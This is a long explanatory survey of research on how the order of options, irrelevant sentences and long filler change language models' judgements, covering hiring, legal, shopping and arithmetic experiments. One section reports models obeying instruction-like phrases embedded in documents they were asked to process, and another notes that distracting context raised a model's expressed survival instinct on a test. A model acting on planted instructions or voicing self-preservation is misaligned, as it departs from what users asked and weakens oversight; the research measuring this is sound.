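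Their document test suggests why thinking might help. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38% of them, the non-thinking version failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it missed the most relevant one. The remaining 34% had no clear explanation. Longer reasoning lets a model compare documents, which should make it less dependent on whichever one it happened to favour.

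Other experiments show that the immunity is not general. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the thinking model QwQ 32B solved 42.5% of puzzles about family relationships with the clues in their original order and 35.8% with the clues shuffled. Its accuracy on seating puzzles fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) compared two orders of the conditions in logic problems and found significant differences in accuracy for every type of problem. Shuffling improved accuracy on one type, possibly because it broke up groups of conditions that had suggested a wrong approach.

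*Tampered ML* (2026) tested stronger models on a harder judgement. A model had to choose between a machine-learning research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw, and the researchers swapped their order. Models often chose the sound proposal in only one order. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, although it could evidently find the flaws, since its explanations of correct choices identified them 92% of the time. Several models also wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second.

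In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an ordinary chain of thought strengthened or reversed position bias in four small models on choices with no right answer.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues if order matters mainly when a model is unsure. QwQ 32B got most of its puzzles wrong, and the flaws in the research proposals were hard to spot. Thinking probably reduces order effects by making models surer of the right answer. If so, the effects should return on problems that are hard even with thinking. "Nearly immune" fairly describes two DeepSeek models on the tests Li and colleagues ran, but it is too strong for thinking models in general.

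### Questions written by models

Models also place answers unevenly when they write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* had ten language models write four-option questions about school subjects and news articles. On the school subjects, Llama models put the correct answer at A most often, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all of them underused D. The researchers measured the imbalance as

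imbalance = Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/4|

where pᵢ is the share of correct answers at position i. The result is 0 for an even spread and 1.5 if every answer is in the same place. Mistral 7B scored 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.66, which means that a third of Gemini's correct answers would have to move to make the spread even. Thinking made only a modest difference, with a score of 0.42 for the thinking version of Qwen3-30B and 0.55 for the ordinary one.

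Asking the models to balance the positions of correct answers helped. On the news articles, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro then spread them almost perfectly evenly, though smaller models still did this less well. The imbalance matters most when one model writes a test and another takes it. If the first tends to put correct answers at B and the second tends to choose B when unsure, the second model's score will overstate its knowledge. Shuffling the finished options with an ordinary program prevents this.

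## Order effects in choices with no right answer

Many decisions that people might hand to a language model have no answer key. Nobody can look up which of two good applicants is better, or how guilty a defendant seems on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers can still present the same material in a different order and see whether the model's decision changes. If a model picks Ann over Ben when Ann comes first, and Ben over Ann when Ben comes first, at most one of these verdicts can reflect a preference between the two. (Models that grade written answers face the same test, which a later section covers.)

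### Résumés and paint colours

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the strongest job candidate or the best colour for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini had written the résumés for four professions at four levels of quality. The colours also came in four tiers, from "ideal" ones such as sky blue to "harsh" ones such as black. The colours were useful because, unlike job candidates, they have no gender or personal name that could sway the choice.

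The options in each comparison came from the same tier, and every pair appeared equally often in both orders. A model without position bias would therefore choose the first option 50% of the time, even if it liked one option much more. The actual percentages at temperature 1 were:

| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
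| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every model favoured the first option in the top tier and the second option in the lowest, though they switched at different points in between. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Yin and colleagues added as a check, showed the same pattern. When choosing between onyx and obsidian for a child's room, it picked whichever came second 98% of the time. A fixed correction for first-position bias would increase the bias for weak options, because models already favour the second one.

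Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare options with a standard learned in training, rating those above the standard higher and those below it lower. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain their results with three options. GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle résumé in three of the four tiers, and at temperature zero it chose the middle colour every time in the third tier. With second-tier colours, Llama 3 8B never chose the middle option and chose the first and last equally often. A smaller test with four colours found strong position preferences in all three models.

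These percentages don't show how often order would decide an ordinary comparison, because Yin and colleagues deliberately used pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. When the options came from neighbouring tiers, the models reliably favoured the one from the better tier.

### Ties and weak preferences

If a model has no preference between two résumés, choosing the first is a harmless way to break the tie. It's more serious if the model does prefer one and order overturns that preference. Yin and colleagues separate these cases by asking about each pair in both orders, at temperature zero and then many times at temperature 1:

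| Type of preference | At temperature zero | At temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option chosen in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Choice depends on position | One option wins more than half the time |
| None (indifference) | Choice depends on position | Each option wins half the time |

In one worked example, option *a* is worth 5 points to the model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, the model chooses *a* when *a* is first (5.2 against 5.1) and *b* when *b* is first (5.3 against 5). Because each option is chosen once, the model appears indifferent, even though *b* is worth slightly more.

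Now suppose that a higher temperature adds a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's score. When *a* is first, it wins if the random number is above −0.1, which happens 62.5% of the time, so *b* wins the other 37.5%. When *b* is first, it wins if the number is above −0.3, which happens 87.5% of the time. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the comparisons, so repeated trials reveal the preference for *b*.

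Llama 3 8B's choice between burgundy and hot pink shows how an order effect can override a preference. At temperature 1, it chose hot pink in 65% of 600 trials split evenly between the two orders, which indicates a preference for hot pink. At temperature zero, however, it nearly always chose whichever colour came second, so it would recommend burgundy if burgundy came second. Yin and colleagues found a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 colour pairs and 5 of the 12 résumé pairs. Chance alone would produce about one in each set, so at least some of these order effects overrode a preference. Most of the preferences were weak, with splits such as 56% to 44%, so the model's choice was only slightly worse by its own standard. The test does not show that the rejected applicant would have been better at the job.

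The method also has trouble finding preferences when position bias is very strong. Suppose a model favours *b* by *d* logits on content and the first position by *β* logits. At temperature 1, its overall chance of choosing *b* is

P(b) = ½ [σ(d + β) + σ(d − β)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

With d = 0.4 and no position bias, *b* wins about 60% of the time. With a position bias of β = 4, *b* wins only 50.7% of the time, and 600 trials can't reliably distinguish that from an even split. GPT-4o-mini's even split between two top-tier résumés is weak evidence of indifference, because the model chose the first top-tier résumé essentially every time in the main experiment.

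Strong position bias can hide social biases. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man's and a woman's second-tier résumés, it chose the first candidate 41% of the time when that candidate was the woman and 6% when it was the man. In the lowest tier, it always chose the second candidate, so an audit using only those résumés would have found no gender bias. Across all tiers, order had a larger effect than gender in all three models.

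*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found similar masking in a reanalysis of models' choices between competing texts. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to favour product descriptions it had written 63% of the time, but the figure was 83% among comparisons where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Order decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own descriptions, and those always count as one win for each side.

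### Evidence in criminal cases

Order can also change a judgement when there is only one thing to judge. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 short versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charges, then gave a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence. The researchers swapped the two blocks and asked for a rating from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the trials, the model also gave a rating after the first block.

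The design came from an earlier experiment with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. Each model made 720 final judgements, about as many as the people had made in total. The average final ratings were:

| | One rating, exonerating evidence last | One rating, incriminating evidence last | Two ratings, exonerating evidence last | Two ratings, incriminating evidence last |
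|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all showed a recency effect, rating the defendant guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last. Averaged over both procedures, the difference in ratings was about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's order effect was less than a third of GPT-4o's, and most of it came from the trials with two ratings.

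The extra rating pushed people's final judgement towards the evidence they had just read, lowering the guilt rating when that evidence was exonerating and raising it when it was incriminating. It raised GPT-4o's guilt ratings in both cases, and noticeably changed GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating evidence came last. The similar size of the average order effect in people and GPT-4o is therefore not good evidence that the same process produced both.

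Bessis and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions. Telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert did not reliably change the order effect in GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Telling it to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Telling it to be ready to justify its judgement increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it.

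The study doesn't establish why these instructions failed, but the answer format plausibly contributed. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't write out any reasoning even when told to reason carefully. Bessis and colleagues avoided asking for a chain of thought because it could have acted like the extra rating they were testing. Their result is a reason to distrust simple instructions, but it doesn't show whether written reasoning would help.

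They call the order effect irrational on the grounds that probability theory gives the same result for two pieces of evidence in either order:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

This is a sound standard when the order is arbitrary, as it was here. But later statements in ordinary writing often correct earlier ones, and a model could have learned to give them more weight for that reason. Swapping the blocks also changed how far each one was from the final question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of order.

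### Products, hotels and tools

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shopping agents, which choose or buy products for a user. The mock online shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomised the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags, and each model made nearly 4,000 choices across eight product categories. They estimated how much each feature affected a product's chance of being chosen. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, the positions would receive the following percentages of choices. Without position bias, each would receive 12.5%.

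| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different positions within it. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner, which Claude favoured least in that row. Position also affected the models' choices when they received the products as a plain text list, so the bias was not a problem with reading screenshots. In the text list, Claude's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times as high when the product was first as when it was last. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, while Gemini favoured third.

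A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by about 113% with Claude, 91% with GPT-4.1 or 17% with Gemini and keep the same chance of selection. The two larger figures are at the edge of the price range the experiment tested, since about two-thirds of the prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original.

Sellers usually have to pay for a better position, and the "Sponsored" tag that comes with it made all three models less likely to choose a product. When the estimated effects of position and tag are combined, a sponsored place in the top row would still offset a price increase of about 96% with Claude and 64% with GPT-4.1, but only 4% with Gemini. In the text list, the tag reduced a product's chances with GPT-4.1 so much that a sponsored product in first place would do worse than an untagged one in last place. These combined estimates assume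 that the tag has the same effect in every position.

An update can also change which position a model favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favoured the bottom row, and the version that replaced it favoured the top. The experiment used no reasoning modes, and all these models are more than a year old, so the particular shares are probably out of date.

Newer studies also find large differences between models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) gave models lists of five hotels. On average, the models recommended a hotel in fifth place 3.7 percentage points less often than one in first place. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. It is unclear from the study how much of the effect came from the hotels' letter labels.

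*Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between two software tools. When neither listing contained praise, OpenAI and DeepSeek models chose the tool listed first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude chose it in 21%. When the listings were identical, one OpenAI model, labelled "nano", chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. This gap disappeared when one tool's limits made it unsuitable for the request.

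The shopping experiment supports the same conclusion. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore position only partly reduced its preference for the first item in the text list. Adding that the user was price-sensitive nearly eliminated it, presumably because the model then had a clear basis for choosing.

Averaging across trials can also make a model that chooses by position look indifferent between products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of sales claims by raising a product's price until models chose it only half the time. If the product comes first in half the trials, a model that always picks the first option will choose it half the time at any price. The researchers excluded Llama-3.1-8B from their comparisons between models because position drove its choices.

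### Models compared with people

People also favour items near the top of a ranking, but the shopping experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether models do so more strongly. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. Both models and people were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but the effect was smaller for the models, which also searched more extensively. The models were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a pattern absent from the human data.

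*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a related influence, the popularity of an option. Thirteen models each chose from 48 song titles, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend, both with and without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. These counts generally swayed the models far more than download counts had swayed people in the older experiment that inspired the study. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download.

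When Hashemi and colleagues also sorted the titles by number of recommendations, 12 of the 13 models moved further from the choices they had made without seeing the numbers. The prompt explained the sorting, so the models may have used the order as information. Even so, each recommendation could move a song up the list for the next model, so a small early lead could grow.

Wadi and Ma found a smaller order effect in models than in people, which counts against a general claim that models are more sensitive to order. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with people doesn't settle the question, because it concerns popularity rather than position alone. Whether models are more sensitive than people depends on the task, and in the legal experiment it also depended on the model. Yin and colleagues describe the preference for middle options and the switch from first to second place as unknown in people,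 but they didn't give people the same choices.

### From simulated tasks to deployed systems

The size of an order effect in a simulated task is a poor guide to how many real decisions it would change, because that depends on how many of those decisions are close. If order decided every close comparison between applicants, but only one comparison in twenty were close, reversing the order would change 5% of the decisions. The share could be much higher if an employer had already narrowed the field to similar candidates. Yin and colleagues' pairs can't be used to estimate this share, because they were designed to be close.

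The harm from order effects also depends on how an employer uses the model. If the model scores each résumé separately, the order of the applicants cannot affect the scores. The employer might also shuffle the applicants or have a person review the result. But if a system always lists applicants alphabetically, the same people could benefit every time, and the total harm could be greater than in an experiment that balances the orders.

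Real cases also contain more information than the simulated ones. A court file doesn't divide neatly into one incriminating block and one exonerating block, and the parties can answer each other's evidence. A real shopper may have a budget or a favourite brand, which would give an agent stronger reasons to choose than the mock shop's request for a generally good product.

Field evidence could settle some of this, but there is little of it for models. Wadi and Ma's field data come from human shoppers, and the hiring, legal and shopping experiments all used simulated decisions. A company with a deployed system could measure the effect by randomising the order of real applicants or products and recording which ones the model chose. It could then track the resulting hires or purchases to see how many of the changes caused by order remained after human review.

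## Experiments that add irrelevant statements to a problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested a problem in which Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months. For a year she needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars, which cost $48. They added that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. Using a chain of thought, the model multiplied $8 by 12, as if a bar lasted one month, and answered $96. When the model was prompted to break the problem into parts first, its solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months and gave an answer of $960. The first mistake doesn't use the number 10, so an irrelevant statement can cause an error even when its number doesn't enter the calculation.

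### One added sentence

Shi and colleagues built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. They generated 58,052 variants with one irrelevant sentence each and tested models on 4,000 of them. With a chain of thought, the accuracy of Codex, a relative of GPT-3, fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, and that of an early GPT-3.5 model fell from 80.0% to 68.4%.

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. Codex got 80.7% of problems right when the sentence was off-topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it fitted the story. Using a name from the problem ("Jeanne's neighbour") also lowered accuracy, while the size of the number made less difference. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is better evidence of distraction than the fall from 95%. Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods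 could solve, so the 95% probably includes some lucky answers that any change to the text might have made wrong.

Codex solved only 6% of the 100 problems correctly whichever of the tested sentences was added. This measure is strict because each problem had about 40 variants. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each variant would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Telling Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy to 77.8%, and giving it a worked example that contained an irrelevant statement raised it to 76.8%. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

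Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added statements that were harder to dismiss as irrelevant. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy (in percent) on such questions, called GSM-NoOp, and on similar questions without the extra clause.

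| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Worked examples helped less reliably here than in GSM-IC. Eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. Eight examples that contained irrelevant clauses didn't change Llama 3 8B's performance and made Phi-3's slightly worse.

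Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The strongest model they tested lost 15 points of accuracy, compared with over 60 for the weakest, and still answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly. Psychological studies cited by Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant information also lowers the accuracy of children and some adults, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show an inability to reason.

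### Clauses that look relevant

An obvious objection to GSM-NoOp is that the phrase "but five of them were a bit smaller" sounds like the start of an exception, so a reasonable reader might suspect that the smaller kiwis shouldn't be counted.

The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. In one, the task is to work out how much more 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, if the buyers intend to give three of the loaves and two of the muffins to charity. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the food left after the donation. That reading is defensible because the condition is part of the question itself. In another, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. Here o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90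 instead of $291, which is wrong on any reading.

The kiwi question is closer to the second case. Suspecting that the clause about size matters is a reason to consider it, but smaller kiwis still count toward the total. The objection also barely applies to GSM-IC's off-topic sentences, because a shoe size is clearly irrelevant to counting fairground tickets, and accuracy was also lower with those sentences. Ambiguity may therefore inflate GSM-NoOp's losses, but it can't explain distraction in general. Giving the same questions to people would show how much it inflates them.

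### Distractors in controlled numbers

A test designer can avoid most of this ambiguity by generating the problem from its solution. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GSM-DC. Each problem starts as a graph where every point is a quantity and every arrow shows that one quantity is needed to compute another. In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets.

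The program then adds distractors. A distractor can be independent of other quantities, such as 4 supermarkets on the Engineering Campus, or it can depend on the solution, such as a number of seafood shops equal to the sum of the three quantities above. Arrows can lead from the solution to a distractor but not from a distractor to the solution, so no distractor can affect the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with two to five reasoning steps and 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, as the distractors increased from 1 to 15, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. A solution counted only if every step was right, so one that calculated an unneeded quantity could fail. The accuracy of final answers fell much less, so the steep falls reflect how tidy the reasoning was more than how often the models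 would have misled a user.

More steps made distractors more harmful. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly a power of the number of distractors *m*:

error ∝ m^δ

For Grok, the reported exponent δ is about 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Grok's scores. Its error rate started at 57%, so growth by a factor of 15^0.49 ≈ 3.8 would take it past 100%. The error rate actually rose to 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exponents.

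The same generator can produce training data. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems and tested it on new ones with distractors. It solved 36% of these after training on clean problems and 78% after training on heavily distracting ones, with no loss of accuracy on clean problems. Training with light distractors, by contrast, cut accuracy on clean problems from 82% to 67%. The best version solved only 19% of problems with more steps than any in training.

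### Documents, chats and text that resembles the question

In practice, models encounter distractors more often in search results and earlier conversation than in problems written to include them. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors of this kind to 11 existing tests of answering questions about documents, reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social bias) and tool use. Each distractor was a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. All seven models tested were thinking models. The table shows their average scores.

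| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

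Lee and colleagues report a drop of "up to 80%", which is the last model's relative fall from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, and one of that model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%. The fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro is large by either average, at 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one.

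Scores fell much more on some tasks than on others. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Some of the document questions may have become legitimately harder, because a passage written to resemble the question can offer false evidence, and a model told to rely on documents has some reason to use it. Lee and colleagues did filter out distractors that helped a model.

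They also argue that random text is enough to make models misaligned. On a test of whether models express a survival instinct, a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7. This supports the claim better than the result they cite, Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, because the 60.5 comes from the hard negatives. With a random document, Gemini scored 90.0 on BBQ.

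Lee and colleagues then sorted the distractors by how similar they were in meaning to the question. The more similar the distractors were, the longer the models reasoned and the less often they answered correctly. Longer distractors didn't produce longer reasoning, so having more to read doesn't explain the effect. Models probably spend tokens working out whether a similar passage matters, and sometimes wrongly treat it as relevant. This fits the GSM-IC result that on-topic sentences reduce accuracy more than off-topic ones.

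Their remedy is a training reward called RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for a correct final answer, even if it was lucky or ignored the documents. RARE adds a reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a model judge checks against the right passage. The scores with hard negatives were:

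| Model | Untrained | Reward for the answer | With RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE itself added about two points each time. In the two smaller models, most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers on noisy inputs. Training the models to imitate good answers, without a reward, usually made them worse.

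### Text that looks like an instruction

A document can also contain phrases that resemble requests. For example, a user might ask for a translation of a text that contains the leftover note "Output as JSON" (a data format). The model should treat the note as part of the text. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested this with DistractionIF, which puts three such phrases in each document. A response passes only if it does the task, follows none of the three phrases and keeps the right format.

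Larger Qwen3 models did worse. With thinking turned off, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Su and colleagues suggest that a small model treats the document as one block of text, while a large one looks for structure in it and finds instructions that nobody gave. But leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better than the rest, so larger models don't always do worse. Some failures may also be defensible, since a human editor who found "revise this paragraph" in a document might well revise it.

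To explain the trend, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They divided the perplexity of distracted responses by that of correct ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the distracted responses were less improbable relative to the correct ones in larger models. But perplexity tends to fall with model size for all text and can't go below 1, which would shrink the ratio anyway. The distracted responses also came from the largest Qwen3 model, and related models may assign them higher probability simply because they write in a similar style.

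Training recovered part of the loss. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 documents, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and document came in one message, and from 63.4% to 66.3% when the document came first. Its general instruction-following did not get worse.

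### Distractors in moral judgements

Some psychology experiments have found that people are more helpful near pleasant smells and less helpful near loud noise. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested language models for a similar effect. They put pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short stories or pictures before moral questions. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. They mainly tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

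In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points compared with no story. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any model, so a neutral story would have produced most of Llama's drop. Tone clearly mattered when Gemma-3-4B judged other people's behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

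Shifts were smaller in GPT-4.1, and on longer accounts of real disputes they had no consistent direction. Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the shifts, and it increased them in Gemma and Llama.

Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is subjective. In one case Qwen3-4B reasoned that a bad experience with a messy roommate "might influence their decision". That is a fair prediction of the person's behavior but a poor guide to what they ought to do. Some of the measured shift may come from models making such predictions instead of moral judgments.

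### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning can help a model notice that a statement is irrelevant, but it can also lead the model to find a use for it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stay accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning gets longer. The researchers then built tasks to search for conditions under which longer reasoning reduces accuracy, and they found several. In one task, they added irrelevant figures to very simple problems, such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. Because they designed the tasks to provoke failures, the results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

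Lee and colleagues found that reasoning gets longer as accuracy falls, but this is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. The experiment did not fix the length of the reasoning, so a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the error.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning training is more informative. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this using 506 questions about images, with true but irrelevant details added. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points of accuracy, and five versions of it with added reasoning training lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its thinking version lost 4.0. Blurring or otherwise degrading the same images instead hurt the accuracy of the reasoning versions about as much as that of the originals, so general fragility doesn't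 explain the extra losses.

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. It mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, which suggests that the distractor often entered its reasoning when it failed. The comparison is limited because five of the six reasoning models come from the same original model, and a difference of 2.8 points is only 14 questions. One of the reasoning models, MMR1, lost more accuracy than its original model but was still slightly more accurate with the distractors present.

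In DistractionIF, thinking hurt Qwen3's dense models of up to about 32 billion parameters but helped all three of its mixture-of-experts models. In GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost the least accuracy of the strong models. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect models from distraction, and its effect depends more on how a model uses the extra tokens than on how many it gets.

### Filtering the prompt first

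Another approach is to remove the distractor before the model answers. In a method called System 2 Attention, a model first rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant parts and then answers from the rewritten version. Telling the model to ignore the distractor, by contrast, leaves it in the input.

Filtering moves the difficulty to the first step. A filter can easily drop a shoe size, but to drop the clause about small kiwis it has to recognize that size doesn't affect the count, which is what the models got wrong. It can also delete facts the problem needs. If filtering raised accuracy from 80% to 90% on problems that kept all their necessary facts, but removed a necessary fact from one problem in nine, the gain would disappear.

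Lee and colleagues tested three related methods, which use a model to refine the prompt, keep notes in an external memory or organise the context into a "playbook". None noticeably improved accuracy with distractors. The methods often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. The same risks apply to any filter that is itself a language model, although the study did not test System 2 Attention directly. Shaw and colleagues propose, but did not test, a more structured version for moral decisions, in which one stage gathers the facts and a separate stage decides from the core facts alone.

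## Long irrelevant context and changes hidden by average accuracy

A long irrelevant passage can mislead a model, as the hard negatives in the previous section did. It might also harm the model's performance just by making the input longer. To separate these effects, researchers pad a question with filler that contains nothing misleading, such as blank spaces or a Shakespeare play, and compare the results with those for the question alone. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a company report on 18 models, gave its name to the decline in reliability with longer inputs.

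### Filler without misleading content

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) built 300 true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. One example is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. They lengthened the inputs from about 250 tokens to 3,000 and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%, although all five models could accept much longer inputs.

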